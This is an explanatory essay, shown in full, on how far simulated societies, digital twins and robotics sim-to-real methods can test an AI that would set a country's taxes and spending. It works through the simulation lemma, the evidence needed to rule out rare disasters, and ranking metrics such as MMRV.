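# Simulated Societies as Tests for an AI That Governs: Agent-Based Models, Digital Twins and the Gap to Reality

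## What it means to test a governing AI in a simulated society

A governing AI is an AI system that itself chooses and carries out measures for a whole society. It would set tax rates and spend the budget, whereas an AI with a bounded task might check tax returns for errors and leave the rest to officials. Anyone considering giving a system that much authority would want to test it first, and a simulated society is the obvious substitute because no real one is available for testing. Economists, engineers and AI researchers have long built simulations to study narrower questions, but it is still unclear how far their methods extend to a whole country.

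Suppose an AI sets one country's income tax, cash benefits and public investment once a year for twenty years. It cuts the school budget in year three, and wages are lower than expected in year eighteen. Nobody can rerun those years with a larger school budget to see what would have changed, and there is no identical country, governed differently, to compare it with. A neighbouring country is a poor substitute because its people, laws and luck differ. Some harm would also remain after a policy was corrected, since restoring a benefit does not change the childhood of someone who has already grown up poor without it. In a full trial on a real country, the AI would already be governing, and its decisions would have real consequences.

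### The loop

The vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. A *policy* is the AI's rule for choosing an action in each situation it may meet. A carbon tax, which most people would call a policy, is here called a *measure*, and the policy is the rule that led the AI to choose it. The distinction matters for testing because a policy covers far more situations than can occur in one history. It specifies what the AI would do if unemployment doubled, even if that never happens. Even a crude AI with three settings for each of its three instruments has 27 choices a year, or about 4 × 10²⁸ possible sequences over twenty years.

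A *simulator* is a program that computes what happens next in a modelled world, given the world's state and an action. A test of the tax-setting AI runs as a loop:

1. *State.* The simulator holds a description of the country at the start of the year: household incomes and savings, firms' order books, the public debt, the condition of the roads.
2. *Action.* The AI receives the part of that description which a government could see, such as published statistics, and its policy returns the year's tax rates, benefit levels and investment budget.
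3. *Next state.* Simulated households and firms respond, and the simulator works out the wages, prices and debts with which the following year begins.
4. *Score.* A formula turns the year's results into a single number, for instance the growth of output or some index of welfare.

After twenty rounds, the tester adds up the scores, resets the country to year one and starts again with different random events or a different policy. The simulator draws the next state s′ from a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a), where s is the current state and a is the action. The policy's result is the average of r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₀ over many runs, where rₜ is the score in year t. The number of steps in the sum, here twenty, is the *horizon*. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits the whole procedure into a few lines of code, including a "reset" command, which no real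 country has.

A small working version of the loop already exists. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose tax settings for a simulated United States from 2014 to 2025. The language model proposed several candidate settings, ran each through the simulator and chose one based on the results. When the score was gross domestic product (GDP), it generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes. Simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.89% higher than when the same language model chose without consulting the simulator. When the score was social welfare, it chose higher, more progressive taxes. Final-year welfare rose by 34.40% and GDP fell by 11.11%.

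The gains are in *simulated* GDP and welfare, so the same model economy was used both to inform the AI's choices and to score them. The AI also reversed its tax choices because the researchers changed the score, and even a perfect simulator would not have shown them which score to use. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good, and that talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems makes no sense without severe qualifications. A test can at most show how well a policy does by a standard that somebody has chosen.

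### Four kinds of simulator

*Equation-based models* are the oldest kind. They use equations to link a country's totals, such as consumption, investment and output. Economists estimated the equations in the large models of the 1950s from past data. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people revise their plans when a government changes its rules, so an equation that fits behaviour under one tax regime may fail under the next. This objection is serious for a governing AI because its job is to change the rules. Mi and colleagues recount that the models developed after Lucas derive behaviour from preferences, technology, budget constraints and expectations. More recent ones also let households differ in wealth and income, which makes the models harder to solve.

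An *agent-based model* simulates many separate agents that follow rules and interact, and the system's overall behaviour emerges from those interactions. In the model economy of *AgentEconomist* (2026), households, firms, a government and a bank deal with one another. A labour market matches households' skills to firms' requirements, and this matching determines wages and employment, so the modeller does not set an unemployment rate. A new payroll tax in such a model would first change what firms do, then what households earn, and only then what the government collects. *EconGym* (2025), a test bed for AI in economic roles, offers 11 types of agent and more than 25 tasks, including jointly managing fiscal, pension and monetary policy. The drawback of agent-based models is that someone must supply a rule for every kind of agent. Some builders now use language models as simulated people instead.

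A *digital twin* is a model of one particular system, fed with fresh data from that system and used to guide decisions about it. The term came out of NASA planning work around 2010, and aerospace engineers were the first to use it widely, for monitoring airframes and engines. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), from the US National Academies, defines it more broadly, to cover any natural, engineered or social system. It requires that the twin be able to predict, and treats as central a two-way link in which data flow from the real system into the model and decisions flow back. By that standard, a simulated country built once from old census tables is not a digital twin. A twin of the country in the example would take in tax receipts, prices and job figures as they arrived, and the AI's measures would go back to the real country. The model would also need repeated checking, because the country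 keeps changing, partly through the AI's own measures.

*Learned world models* replace most of the hand-written rules with a machine-learning system that infers from recorded data how one state follows another. An AI then practises in the futures that the model predicts. This works best where data are dense, as in video, where each frame follows closely on the last. Economic records are much sparser. A household survey may show what families bought after a shock, with no matching record of how firms and markets responded. Mi and colleagues therefore combined a neural network, which learns from US survey data how households spend and work, with standard economic equations for the rest of the model.

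Mixtures of this kind are common, and the more informative difference between simulators may be how closely they stay tied to a real economy. Han and colleagues rank economic simulators in six levels. From lowest to highest, these are agents with fixed rules, agents that adapt, agents built on language models, agents that evolve by themselves, worlds whose institutions also change, and a digital twin that its builders keep in line with real observations. In their survey of the literature, they found most work at the lower levels, and little with lasting empirical alignment or validated economic mechanisms.

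A simulator's position on such a ladder does not by itself make it good enough for a given test. That depends on its *fidelity*, which is how closely its behaviour matches the real system in the respects that matter for the decision. A model that forecasts next year's tax receipts to within a percent may contain nothing about schooling, and so have no fidelity for decisions about the school budget over twenty years. The National Academies likewise define validation, the check of a model against the real world, in terms of the model's intended uses. Their full report, *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), ties the right level of fidelity to the quantities to be predicted, the available computing power and the acceptable cost.

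### Why simulate at all

Simulation is useful because it allows controlled experiments that would be slow or harmful in a real country. To study government borrowing, Mi and colleagues compared three paths of public debt with a reference path and ran each path to 2050 five times. One such run in a real country would take more than three decades and leave real debts. The simulated runs also had the same starting state, behavioural rules and random events, so any difference between results came from the borrowing alone, which no historical comparison between governments can ensure. A tester can also try things that would be indefensible on real people, such as a ruinous tax or a pandemic in the worst possible year. *Eco3S* (2026), a framework for simulating social and economic systems, is meant to let researchers assess the consequences of a measure before anyone implements it.

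Engineers have long relied on the same advantages. Maintenance crews judge when an aircraft engine needs work using models updated with data from each flight, and power grid operators calculate whether the network can cope without a line before they switch it off. Governments use simulations too. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) notes their long record in transport, public health and economics, though the paper is mostly a warning about them. Human ministers already act on imperfect models, and a governing AI would hardly be safer for having skipped simulation altogether.

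However, the record of digital twins in engineering applies only partly to societies. Mechanics can compare an engine with others of the same design and open it up. Expectations also don't affect how an engine runs, whereas households and firms, as Han and colleagues stress, act on their beliefs about the economy and thereby change it. An announcement that an AI will set taxes for twenty years could alter saving and investment before the AI has done anything. Even within engineering, the National Academies repeatedly heard that publicity about digital twins exceeds the evidence of their success, and they found many potential uses that existing computers can't handle.

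### Four uses, with rising demands

Whether a simulated society is accurate enough depends on what the tester uses it for. Testers need to distinguish four uses, because evidence that is ample for one can be nearly worthless for another.

*Exploring ideas* is the least demanding purpose, because the simulator needs little more than a plausible mechanism. In the tax experiment by Mi and colleagues, lower income tax raised take-home pay, people worked longer hours, output grew, and consumption followed. An economist can look for this chain of effects in real data. If it turns out to be false, the economist has wasted some research time.

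*Finding failures* is more demanding. The tester searches for situations in which the policy does badly, such as a recession in which the AI raises taxes to balance the budget and so deepens the slump. The simulator has to be realistic enough to produce such situations, although even a single failure found in a rough model is useful, because people can then examine the policy's reasoning directly. Luo and colleagues give the example of a simulated crowd at a large event, which could expose the blind spots of an evacuation plan before any emergency. Finding no failures is much less informative. When Mi and colleagues ran their simulator from 2014, it did not produce the contraction of 2020. They then imposed the pandemic by hand, as a cut in working hours, and the model got the direction of the main changes right, with output and consumption falling and the ratio of debt to GDP rising. So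 the model could trace the effects of a shock that somebody had thought of, but it did not predict the shock. If an AI governs well for twenty simulated years without a pandemic, that record is no evidence of how it would handle one.

*Ranking policies* means deciding which of two does better. Some errors cancel in such a comparison: a simulator that overstates growth by one percentage point under both policies still ranks them correctly. But it must get the effect of the difference between the policies right, and even well-grounded models can produce different results for such effects. Mi and colleagues fed the same path of heavy early borrowing into their own simulator and into their version of an established life-cycle model by the economist Mark Gertler. In both, consumption rose and total investment fell in the short run. But output rose by 0.098% in their simulator and fell by 0.489%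 in the life-cycle model, so a tester ranking borrowing plans by output would reach opposite conclusions depending on the model. Mi and colleagues say their comparison cannot establish which model is correct. Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used an agent-based economy with households, firms, a central bank and a government. They found that small changes to the model noticeably reduced the effectiveness of policies that an AI had optimised in it. Training against deliberately altered versions of the model made the policies more robust, even to kinds of change not included in the training, though the alterations were themselves simulated.

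*Certifying one policy as safe* is the hardest. The claim might be that, with the AI in charge of the real country, the chance of unemployment passing 15% at any time in twenty years stays below one in a thousand. When two policies are compared, errors that affect both can cancel. With only one policy, the simulator has to get the levels themselves right, as well as rare events and conditions that no past government created but this AI might. Running the simulator a hundred thousand times would give a precise estimate of how often the disaster occurs in the simulator, but that estimate is only as accurate for the country as the simulator is. The usual way to check a simulator's accuracy is to compare its predictions with outcomes, but, as Luo and colleagues point out, nobody can observe the outcomes of choices that were never made.

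Each step from exploration to certification generally relies more on the simulator being right about the real country, and leaves less room to catch its mistakes with other evidence. The order is rough, though, because telling apart two nearly equal policies can take more accuracy than certifying that a policy stays within a very generous limit.

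## Deciding how accurate the simulator has to be

A tester who relies on a simulator needs to know how much a small error in each simulated month can distort the result of a run that lasts decades. A theorem from reinforcement learning, the *simulation lemma*, gives a ceiling on the error in a policy's total score, based on the largest error the simulator makes in any single step. Testers can also decide how much error in the total score they can tolerate and use the lemma to calculate how accurate each step has to be.

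Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the first version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, for a program that explores an unknown environment and builds a model of it. They needed to know how often the program must visit a state before its model of that state is good enough for planning. Their lemma guarantees that the model is good enough if every transition probability, the chance of moving from one particular state to another, is correct to within a tolerance that shrinks with the square of the number of states. Doubling the number of states cuts the permitted error to a quarter. This condition would be impossible to meet in practice for a society, since thirty yes-or-no facts about a country already make about a billion possible states. Later researchers replaced the condition on each probability with one on their combined error, and the formula no longer included the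 number of states.

### The simulation lemma

The lemma compares how the same policy does in two worlds, one real and one simulated, which have the same possible states and actions. The score for each step, which reinforcement learning calls a reward, lies between 0 and 1. Three symbols describe the rest:

- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much the future counts. A score t steps ahead has γᵗ times the weight of the same score today. A policy's *value* is its expected total after this weighting, and the most it can be is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ).
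- ε_R is the largest error in the simulator's score for any state.
- ε_T is the largest error in the simulator's forecast of the next state. To find the error for one state, take the gap between the simulated and the real probability of each possible next state, ignore the signs, and add up the gaps. If the simulator puts the chance of a recession next month at 2% and the true chance is 2.5%, the gap is 0.005 for "recession" and 0.005 for "no recession", which makes 0.01. Half of that total, 0.005, is the amount of probability that the simulator has put in the wrong place.

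Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved that the policy's simulated value and its real value differ by at most

1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R) / (1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

The first term is the highest possible value. The second is the sum of scores that start at 1−ε_R and shrink at every step, partly because of discounting and partly because the two worlds diverge.

Small monthly errors add up. With ε_T at 0.01, the simulator misplaces at most half a percentage point of probability each month. If 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated copies of the country start in the same state, at least 995 of the real copies still have a simulated counterpart in the same state after one month. At least 99.5% of those still match after two months, and so on. The copies that no longer match have different wages and debts, so the AI reacts to them differently, and in the worst case they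 never match again. At least 94% of the copies still match after a year, but after twenty years the guarantee covers only 30% of them.

Before Lobel and Parr, the standard form of the lemma set the ceiling at ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²). Its proof in effect assumes that the simulator loses another 0.5% of the original 1,000 copies every month, so over a long enough run the total lost exceeds 1,000. Lobel and Parr count each copy as lost only once.

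### A worked example

Suppose the AI adjusts taxes and benefits every month, with γ = 0.99. The simulator scores every state correctly, so ε_R = 0. The highest possible value is 1/0.01, or 100. With a step error ε_T of 0.01, the second term is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995) = 1/0.01495, or about 66.9. The simulator can therefore be wrong by 33.1 points, about a third of the maximum, compared with 49.5 points under the standard form.

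| Step error ε_T | Ceiling on the value error, standard form | Ceiling on the value error, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 495% of the maximum | 83% |
| 0.01 | 49.5% | 33% |
| 0.001 | 4.95% | 4.7% |

A ceiling of 495% is useless, because no value can be wrong by more than 100% of the maximum. The newer form never exceeds 100%, but it barely helps a tester who wants high accuracy, because the two forms give nearly the same result when errors are small. Keeping the value error to 5% requires an ε_T of about 0.001, so the simulator can misplace at most about 0.05 percentage points of probability in any month.

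Lobel and Parr also use a world with only two states to show that the ceiling can't be lowered. For a country, suppose the simulated economy stays prosperous forever and scores 1 every month, while the real economy has a 0.5% chance each month of falling into a permanent slump that scores 0. The simulated value is 100 and the real value is 66.9, a gap as large as the formula allows. Past data might not expose the mistake, because a country with that monthly risk has more than a one-in-three chance of going sixteen years without a slump.

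The time horizon matters as much as the step error. Lobel and Parr give a second formula for a fixed number of steps without discounting. With monthly steps and an ε_T of 0.01, the error can reach 2.7% of the maximum value after one year, 13% after five years and 42% after twenty. Discounting can make the task look easier than it is. A monthly γ of 0.99 gives welfare a year from now 11% less weight, which is a steep discount for a government deciding on schools or pensions. A discount rate of about 3% a year corresponds to a monthly γ of roughly 0.9975. With the same step error, the total error can then reach two-thirds of the maximum value, and keeping it to 5% requires an ε_T of about 0.00026.

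Descriptions of this growth differ mostly in the unit. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls it quadratic in the horizon because it measures error in points, and the maximum number of points also rises with the horizon. As a share of that maximum, the error grows linearly, as in the standard column of the table. The survey gives this growth as the reason some researchers run a learned simulator for fewer than about ten steps at a time. A twenty-year test in monthly steps has 240 steps. Yearly steps would reduce that to twenty, but a year is harder to forecast than a month, so the tester gains only if the yearly forecasts are themselves good.

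These figures are for judging a policy chosen in advance. If the AI instead picks the policy that scores best in the simulator, the possible loss doubles, because the simulator may overrate that policy and also underrate the one that is actually best. With ε_T at 0.001, the AI's choice could fall short of the best available policy by up to 9.4% of the maximum value.

### Which errors matter

The lemma assumes that every state has the largest error and that all the errors push the same way. Luo, Xu and colleagues point out that the maximum error over all states and actions is hard to achieve or even to assess. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives an exact formula that is a less pessimistic starting point. For each state, the formula multiplies the error in every next-state probability by that next state's value in the simulator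 and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over the states that the tested policy reaches in the real world and multiplies by γ/(1−γ).

Errors can cancel in that average. A simulator that overestimates recoveries and underestimates booms may still get the average nearly right, and confusing two futures of equal value doesn't change it. But a tester can't count on this without an independent reason to think the errors are balanced.

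The average also shows that the simulator's mistakes matter most in situations the AI's policy often brings about, and do no harm in those it never creates. But the data come from earlier governments, which may rarely have been in the situations the AI would bring about. Suppose the AI would spend 20% of its time running very large budget surpluses, and such years make up 1% of the record. A simulator with an average step error of 0.001 across the record could then have an average error of up to 0.02 along the AI's path. If no government ever ran such surpluses, the record sets no limit on the error, and someone would have to try them on a small scale to measure it. A 2026 extension of the lemma deals with field experiments of this kind.

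A further difficulty is that a "state" describes the whole country, so small errors about each person can add up to a large error about the state. Suppose each of a country's million workers has a 1.0% chance of losing their job this month, and the simulator uses 1.1%. In reality about 10,000 people lose their jobs, give or take a hundred or so, and in the simulator about 11,000 do. The two totals almost never match, let alone the lists of people. So ε_T is close to 2, the highest it can be, and the ceiling on the value error is 99% of the maximum. Yet a forecast this close would be adequate for many decisions.

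No simulator will match the full joint state of millions of people to within 0.001. A tester can, however, require that accuracy for a coarse description containing only what matters for the decision, such as whether unemployment is under 5%, between 5% and 10%, between 10% and 15%, or higher. Jiang gives the condition under which this is legitimate, called *bisimulation*. Any two detailed states with the same coarse description must have the same score and the same probability of moving to each coarse description, whatever the AI does. The guarantee then covers policies that depend only on the coarse description.

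Both conditions are hard to meet in practice. Unemployment of 6% among people briefly between jobs leads to a different future from 6% among people who have been out of work for years, so the description has to include how long people have been unemployed, and probably their savings too. The guarantee also would not cover an AI that reads individual tax records.

Jiang gives another way to treat near misses fairly. In the lemma, predicting unemployment of 6.1% when the truth is 6.0% is as bad as predicting 30%, because both are the wrong state. If a policy's value changes smoothly with unemployment, the tester can use the size of the miss instead. Suppose one extra percentage point changes the value of the rest of the run by at most half a point out of 100, and the simulator's monthly forecasts are off by 0.1 percentage points on average. The value error is then at most 99 × 0.5 × 0.1, or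 about 5 points. An economist could check this standard. It fails near thresholds such as a bank run or a debt default, where a small difference in the state has a large effect on what follows.

Choosing the wrong measure of accuracy can also lead a tester to choose the wrong simulator. Many learned simulators predict a single next state, and their builders train them to keep that prediction close to the outcome on average. If a banking crisis has a 50% chance of happening, the closest single prediction is a state halfway between crisis and no crisis, which never occurs. Jiang suggests that such mismatched measures explain much of learned simulators' reputation for accumulating errors.

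He also constructs a small case in which a false model has a lower prediction error than the true one. In economic terms, the economy either slumps or overheats, with equal chance. Extra spending scores 1 in a slump and 0 otherwise, and saving does the reverse. In the false simulator the economy is always in between, and either measure scores 1/2. The tester replays a record of randomly chosen measures and compares predicted scores with actual ones. The false simulator has an average squared error of 1/4 and the true one 1/2, because the true one draws slumps at random and is wrong half the time. But a policy of spending when the economy slumps and saving when it overheats scores 1 in reality, while the false simulator predicts 1/2. More data would not stop the tester from choosing the false simulator.

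### Rare disasters

A simulator can be accurate about average welfare and still miss catastrophes. One that meets the 5% standard, with ε_T at 0.001, could lack a kind of crisis that has a 0.05% chance of striking the real country each month. Over twenty years the real chance of that crisis is 1 − 0.9995²⁴⁰, or about 11%, but the simulator would never produce it. To support the claim that unemployment has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing 15% within twenty years, the monthly chance of a missed disaster must stay below about four in a million. That is more than a hundred times stricter than the 5% standard.

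Running the simulator many times reduces a different uncertainty, about how often its runs end in disaster. If each run has probability p of ending in disaster, the chance that n independent runs all avoid it is (1−p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n runs without a disaster, a tester can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below about 3/n. If the limit on that rate is one in a thousand, 3,000 twenty-year runs without a disaster are enough.

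But this is only the failure rate inside the simulator. If the simulator's rules leave out a kind of crisis, that crisis won't occur in any of the 3,000 runs. This is a *structural error*, which adjusting parameters can't fix. Getting the same evidence from real countries would take 60,000 years of government by the same AI.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the same calculation for self-driving cars on real roads. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the fleet had any deaths, it would need more miles. Showing that its death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles,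 or roughly 500 years with the same hundred cars. Showing that its rate of reported injuries is no higher would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury, because injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths.

Robotaxis have since come close to the 275 million miles. According to its own figures, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had. However, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was killed by another vehicle. This death counts because the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, and one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

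The evidence also applies only to conditions like those in which it was collected. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), notes that the calculation assumes no change in the system or in how people use it. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). For a governing AI, the assumption of no change would be hard to defend, because the AI's own measures alter the conditions from year to year. Waymo could also start with a few cars and add more as the record grew, whereas a country has only one government at a time.

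Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that could supplement test driving, but they expect some uncertainty to remain even with those methods. Going by their injury figure, testers of a governing AI can learn about common, moderate harms, such as a family losing a benefit by mistake, from far less evidence than they would need to learn about the risk of national collapse. Those harms are worth measuring for their own sake, but a low rate of them does not show that the risk of collapse is low.

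### Accuracy for each use

A crude simulator can still be worth building. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, a 2025 post on Jiang's website, distinguishes simulators that produce a policy for real use from rough ones used to debug a procedure. In the post's example of a wireless network, accurately modeling how the beams reflect might be a research project in itself, but a rough model can show whether the data collection, training and evaluation work together. The developers then discard the policy it produced. Someone testing a governing AI could likewise use a rough simulated country to check that the AI reads the statistics correctly and that the scoring formula works.

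Ranking two policies requires more accuracy than that, and how much depends on the gap between their values. In the worst case, the simulator overestimates one policy's value and underestimates the other's, so each error must be less than half the simulated gap to guarantee the right ranking. If the gap is 40% of the maximum value, an ε_T of about 0.005 is enough. A gap of 5% requires an ε_T of about 0.0005, which is stricter than the standard for estimating one policy's value to within 5%. These limits can be looser if the two policies share some of the error.

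The step errors below are worst-case figures for monthly steps, with γ at 0.99 and no scoring error. They apply to a coarse description of the country. The disaster figures cover twenty years without discounting.

| Use | What the simulator has to get right | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring ideas | A plausible mechanism and, ideally, the direction of the main effects | No fixed limit on ε_T, provided that somebody checks the idea against real data |
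| Finding failures | Situations that could really occur, though not how often they occur | No fixed limit on ε_T for a failure that people can confirm by other means; finding none proves little |
| Ranking policies | The difference in value between the policies, in the states that either one reaches | ε_T of about 0.005 for a gap of 40% of the maximum value, and 0.0005 for a gap of 5% |
| Certifying a policy: average welfare | The policy's own value, including in conditions that no past government created | ε_T of about 0.001 for an error of at most 5% of the maximum value |
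| Certifying a policy: rare disasters | Every route to the disaster, and how likely each one is | For a limit of one in a thousand over twenty years, at least 3,000 clean runs and a chance of missed disasters well below four in a million a month |

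## Measuring the gap between simulation and reality: the methods of robotics

A limit on a simulator's error is useful only if the tester can measure that error. Roboticists do this directly by running the same policy in a simulator and on a real machine and comparing how often it succeeds in each. Nobody can do that with a governing AI before it governs, but the methods roboticists have built around the comparison show what a trustworthy simulated test needs and how much of it a society could provide.

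### Two gaps

In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) distinguish the *reality gap* from the *performance gap*. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The performance gap is the difference between how well a particular policy does in the simulator and how well it does in reality.

The main part of the reality gap is the dynamics gap, which they define as the average of

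D( P_sim(s′ | s, a), P_real(s′ | s, a) )

over the states s and actions a that occur in the real world. D is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If D is the sum of differences that defines ε_T in the simulation lemma, the dynamics gap is the average of that error, whereas the lemma uses the maximum. A perception gap does the same for what the policy observes in each state. The performance gap of a policy π is

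|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the policy's expected total score.

A small reality gap can cause a large performance gap. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of real scenes from short video scans. Slight differences in lighting and missing shadows between objects, which a person would hardly notice, considerably changed how well robot arms performed. A large reality gap can also cause only a small performance gap. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy that tolerates the differences between simulation and reality can succeed in both. They cite work in which a model that was accurate mainly around high-scoring behaviour led to better control than one designed to be equally accurate everywhere.

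For a governing AI, the performance gap matters more than the reality gap, because people will live with the results of its decisions in the real country. Researchers can learn something about the reality gap from past data, but the performance gap of an AI that has never governed is unknown.

### Where the errors come from

The reality gap consists of many separate errors, and most of those that Aljalbout and colleagues list have a counterpart in a simulated country.

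Errors in *dynamics* are wrong predictions of what happens next. For example, robot simulators rarely include the battery. A real battery's voltage drops under load, which weakens the motors, so a robot trained in simulation to accelerate hard may not move as far or as fast as intended. A model economy would have the same kind of error if it left out household debt and therefore predicted that indebted families keep spending when their wages fall.

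*Sensing* errors concern what the policy observes. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to a sensor's readings. A real depth camera becomes less precise with distance and loses data at the edges of objects, so a policy trained on the simpler noise can fail. A governing AI that had practised with exact, timely statistics would have to work with figures that statistical offices publish late and then revise.

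*Actuation* is the path from a command to its effect. A simulated motor usually delivers the commanded force at once, while a real one lags, and the manufacturer's hidden filters may change the command. In government, that path runs through a tax office and employers' payroll systems.

Robot simulators model people even more crudely, usually as simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions to the robot, because human behaviour depends on context and is often irrational. A policy can then come to depend on reactions that real people don't have. A robot arm can avoid much of this problem by working away from people, but a governing AI can't, because people's behaviour makes up most of its environment.

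Even the score can differ between simulation and reality. A simulator records every collision exactly, so developers can include collisions in the score even though the real robot cannot detect them all. Similarly, a simulation of a country can record every household's welfare exactly, but a real government has to estimate it from surveys.

### Narrowing the gap

Developers often start by fitting the simulator to the real machine, which engineers call *system identification*. They record a real robot's movements together with the commands that produced them, give the same commands to the simulated robot, and compare the two paths. The replay error is

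(1/T) × Σ ‖s_sim,t − s_real,t‖²,

the average squared distance between the simulated and real states over T steps. The developers then adjust quantities such as friction, mass and delays until the error is small. If the simulator's equations are themselves wrong, no setting may be good enough, and some developers train a neural network to supply what is missing. One such network adds the forces on a fast-flying drone that its aerodynamic equations leave out.

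A simulation can fit the data closely and still have the wrong explanation. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block across a table. If the block is hard to push, it may be heavy, the friction may be high, or both. Many combinations of mass and friction reproduce the push equally well, but they imply different forces for lifting the block. Economists face the same problem when families spend less after a tax rise. The families may have run short of money, or they may expect worse to come, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts for a tax that everybody knows is temporary.

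Developers can account for this uncertainty with *domain randomisation*. They choose a range for each uncertain quantity, draw new values for each training run, and train one policy to do well across all the resulting simulators. For the tax-setting AI, simulated workers might respond strongly to income tax in one run and hardly at all in the next.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of a related method. Its system turns a video of a real tabletop into a simulated copy and generates variants, such as ones with differently shaped objects. The researchers trained a two-armed robot entirely in simulation to put a pot on a stove. In real trials with unfamiliar pots, the robot succeeded 14% of the time after training with only the copied pot, and 64% of the time when the training also included nine variants.

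The case for domain randomisation depends on the real world lying inside the family of simulators, or close enough to one of them. Aljalbout and colleagues say informally that the policy should be robust to many settings, "including the ones representing the real world". Training does not check whether those settings include the real world. Widening the ranges helps only with quantities that the model already contains, so it can't correct a structural error. For example, if every simulated country lacks banks, no range of wages and prices will produce a bank run. An adversary that picks the worst settings, as in the economic experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, can't correct a structural error either.

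Other methods adjust the policy once it is running on the real robot. In *rapid motor adaptation*, developers use the simulator to train a network that infers the properties of the surroundings, and the policy uses these inferences to adjust its actions. Developers can also test the robot, correct the simulator's settings, retrain the policy and repeat. A governing AI could use the same cycle, but each year of results would take a year to collect, and its mistakes would affect real people.

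Real data also help when developers mix them with simulated data in training. Ranawaka and colleagues trained π0.5, a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, to put a marker away in a drawer. It succeeded in 20% of real trials after training on simulated demonstrations, in 60% after training on 50 real ones, and in 92% after training on both. Simulated data may sometimes be nearly as good as real data. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, report similar performance at every mixture, from all simulated to all real. However, their simulator was a video model trained on recordings of robot interactions, so the simulated data also depended on real experience. For a governing AI, the nearest thing to real demonstrations is the record of human governments, which contains few examples of any one decision.

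A more modest remedy, limiting how quickly the system acts, may transfer better to government. Aljalbout and colleagues note that robots are less sensitive to errors in the model when they move slowly and avoid aggressive manoeuvres. An AI that could change each tax rate only slightly in any year would stay closer to conditions on record, where economists can check the simulator, but it would also respond slowly to a crisis.

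### Checking a simulator as a judge

A simulator used for training can be quite wrong and still produce a policy that works, and the developers will find out whether it does when they try it on the robot. But a simulator used as a test has to predict how a policy will perform in reality. To check its predictions, roboticists run several policies many times each in paired real and simulated settings and compare the success rates.

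They usually report two numbers. One is the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if the simulated success rates rise in a straight line with the real ones, close to 0 if there is no linear relation, and negative if policies that do better in reality tend to score worse in simulation. It does not measure the level of the scores, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still have an r of 1.

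The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) weighs each ranking mistake by how much it matters in reality. For each policy, the tester looks for others whose order relative to it differs between simulation and reality, and takes the largest real difference in success rate among them. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |xᵢ − xⱼ| × vᵢⱼ ),

where xᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator gets the order of i and j wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Swapping two policies that are nearly equal in reality adds almost nothing to the MMRV, while preferring a bad policy to a good one adds a lot.

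Two tasks from Ranawaka and colleagues show how the measures work in practice. The three models in the table, including GR00T N1.6 from the chip company NVIDIA, turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Each model trained on 50 real demonstrations per task.

| Model | Stacking dishes, real | Stacking dishes, simulated | Throwing away trash, real | Throwing away trash, simulated |
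|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% | 20% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% | 48% | 4% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In dish stacking, π0 has a performance gap of 66 percentage points, yet the MMRV is zero. The simulator correctly ranked GR00T N1.6 last, and ranking π0.5 above π0 does not raise the MMRV because those two tied in reality. This is only limited evidence that the simulator ranks models reliably, since a random ordering of the three would also put GR00T N1.6 last one time in three.

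For throwing away trash, π0 and GR00T N1.6 both scored zero in simulation, but their success rates in reality differed by 20 points. The formula counts this error for one of the three models, so the MMRV is 0.20/3, or 0.067. The correlation is 0.910, but it depends entirely on π0.5 succeeding in one of its 25 simulated attempts (4%). Without that success, all three models would have scored zero in simulation, and the correlation would have been undefined.

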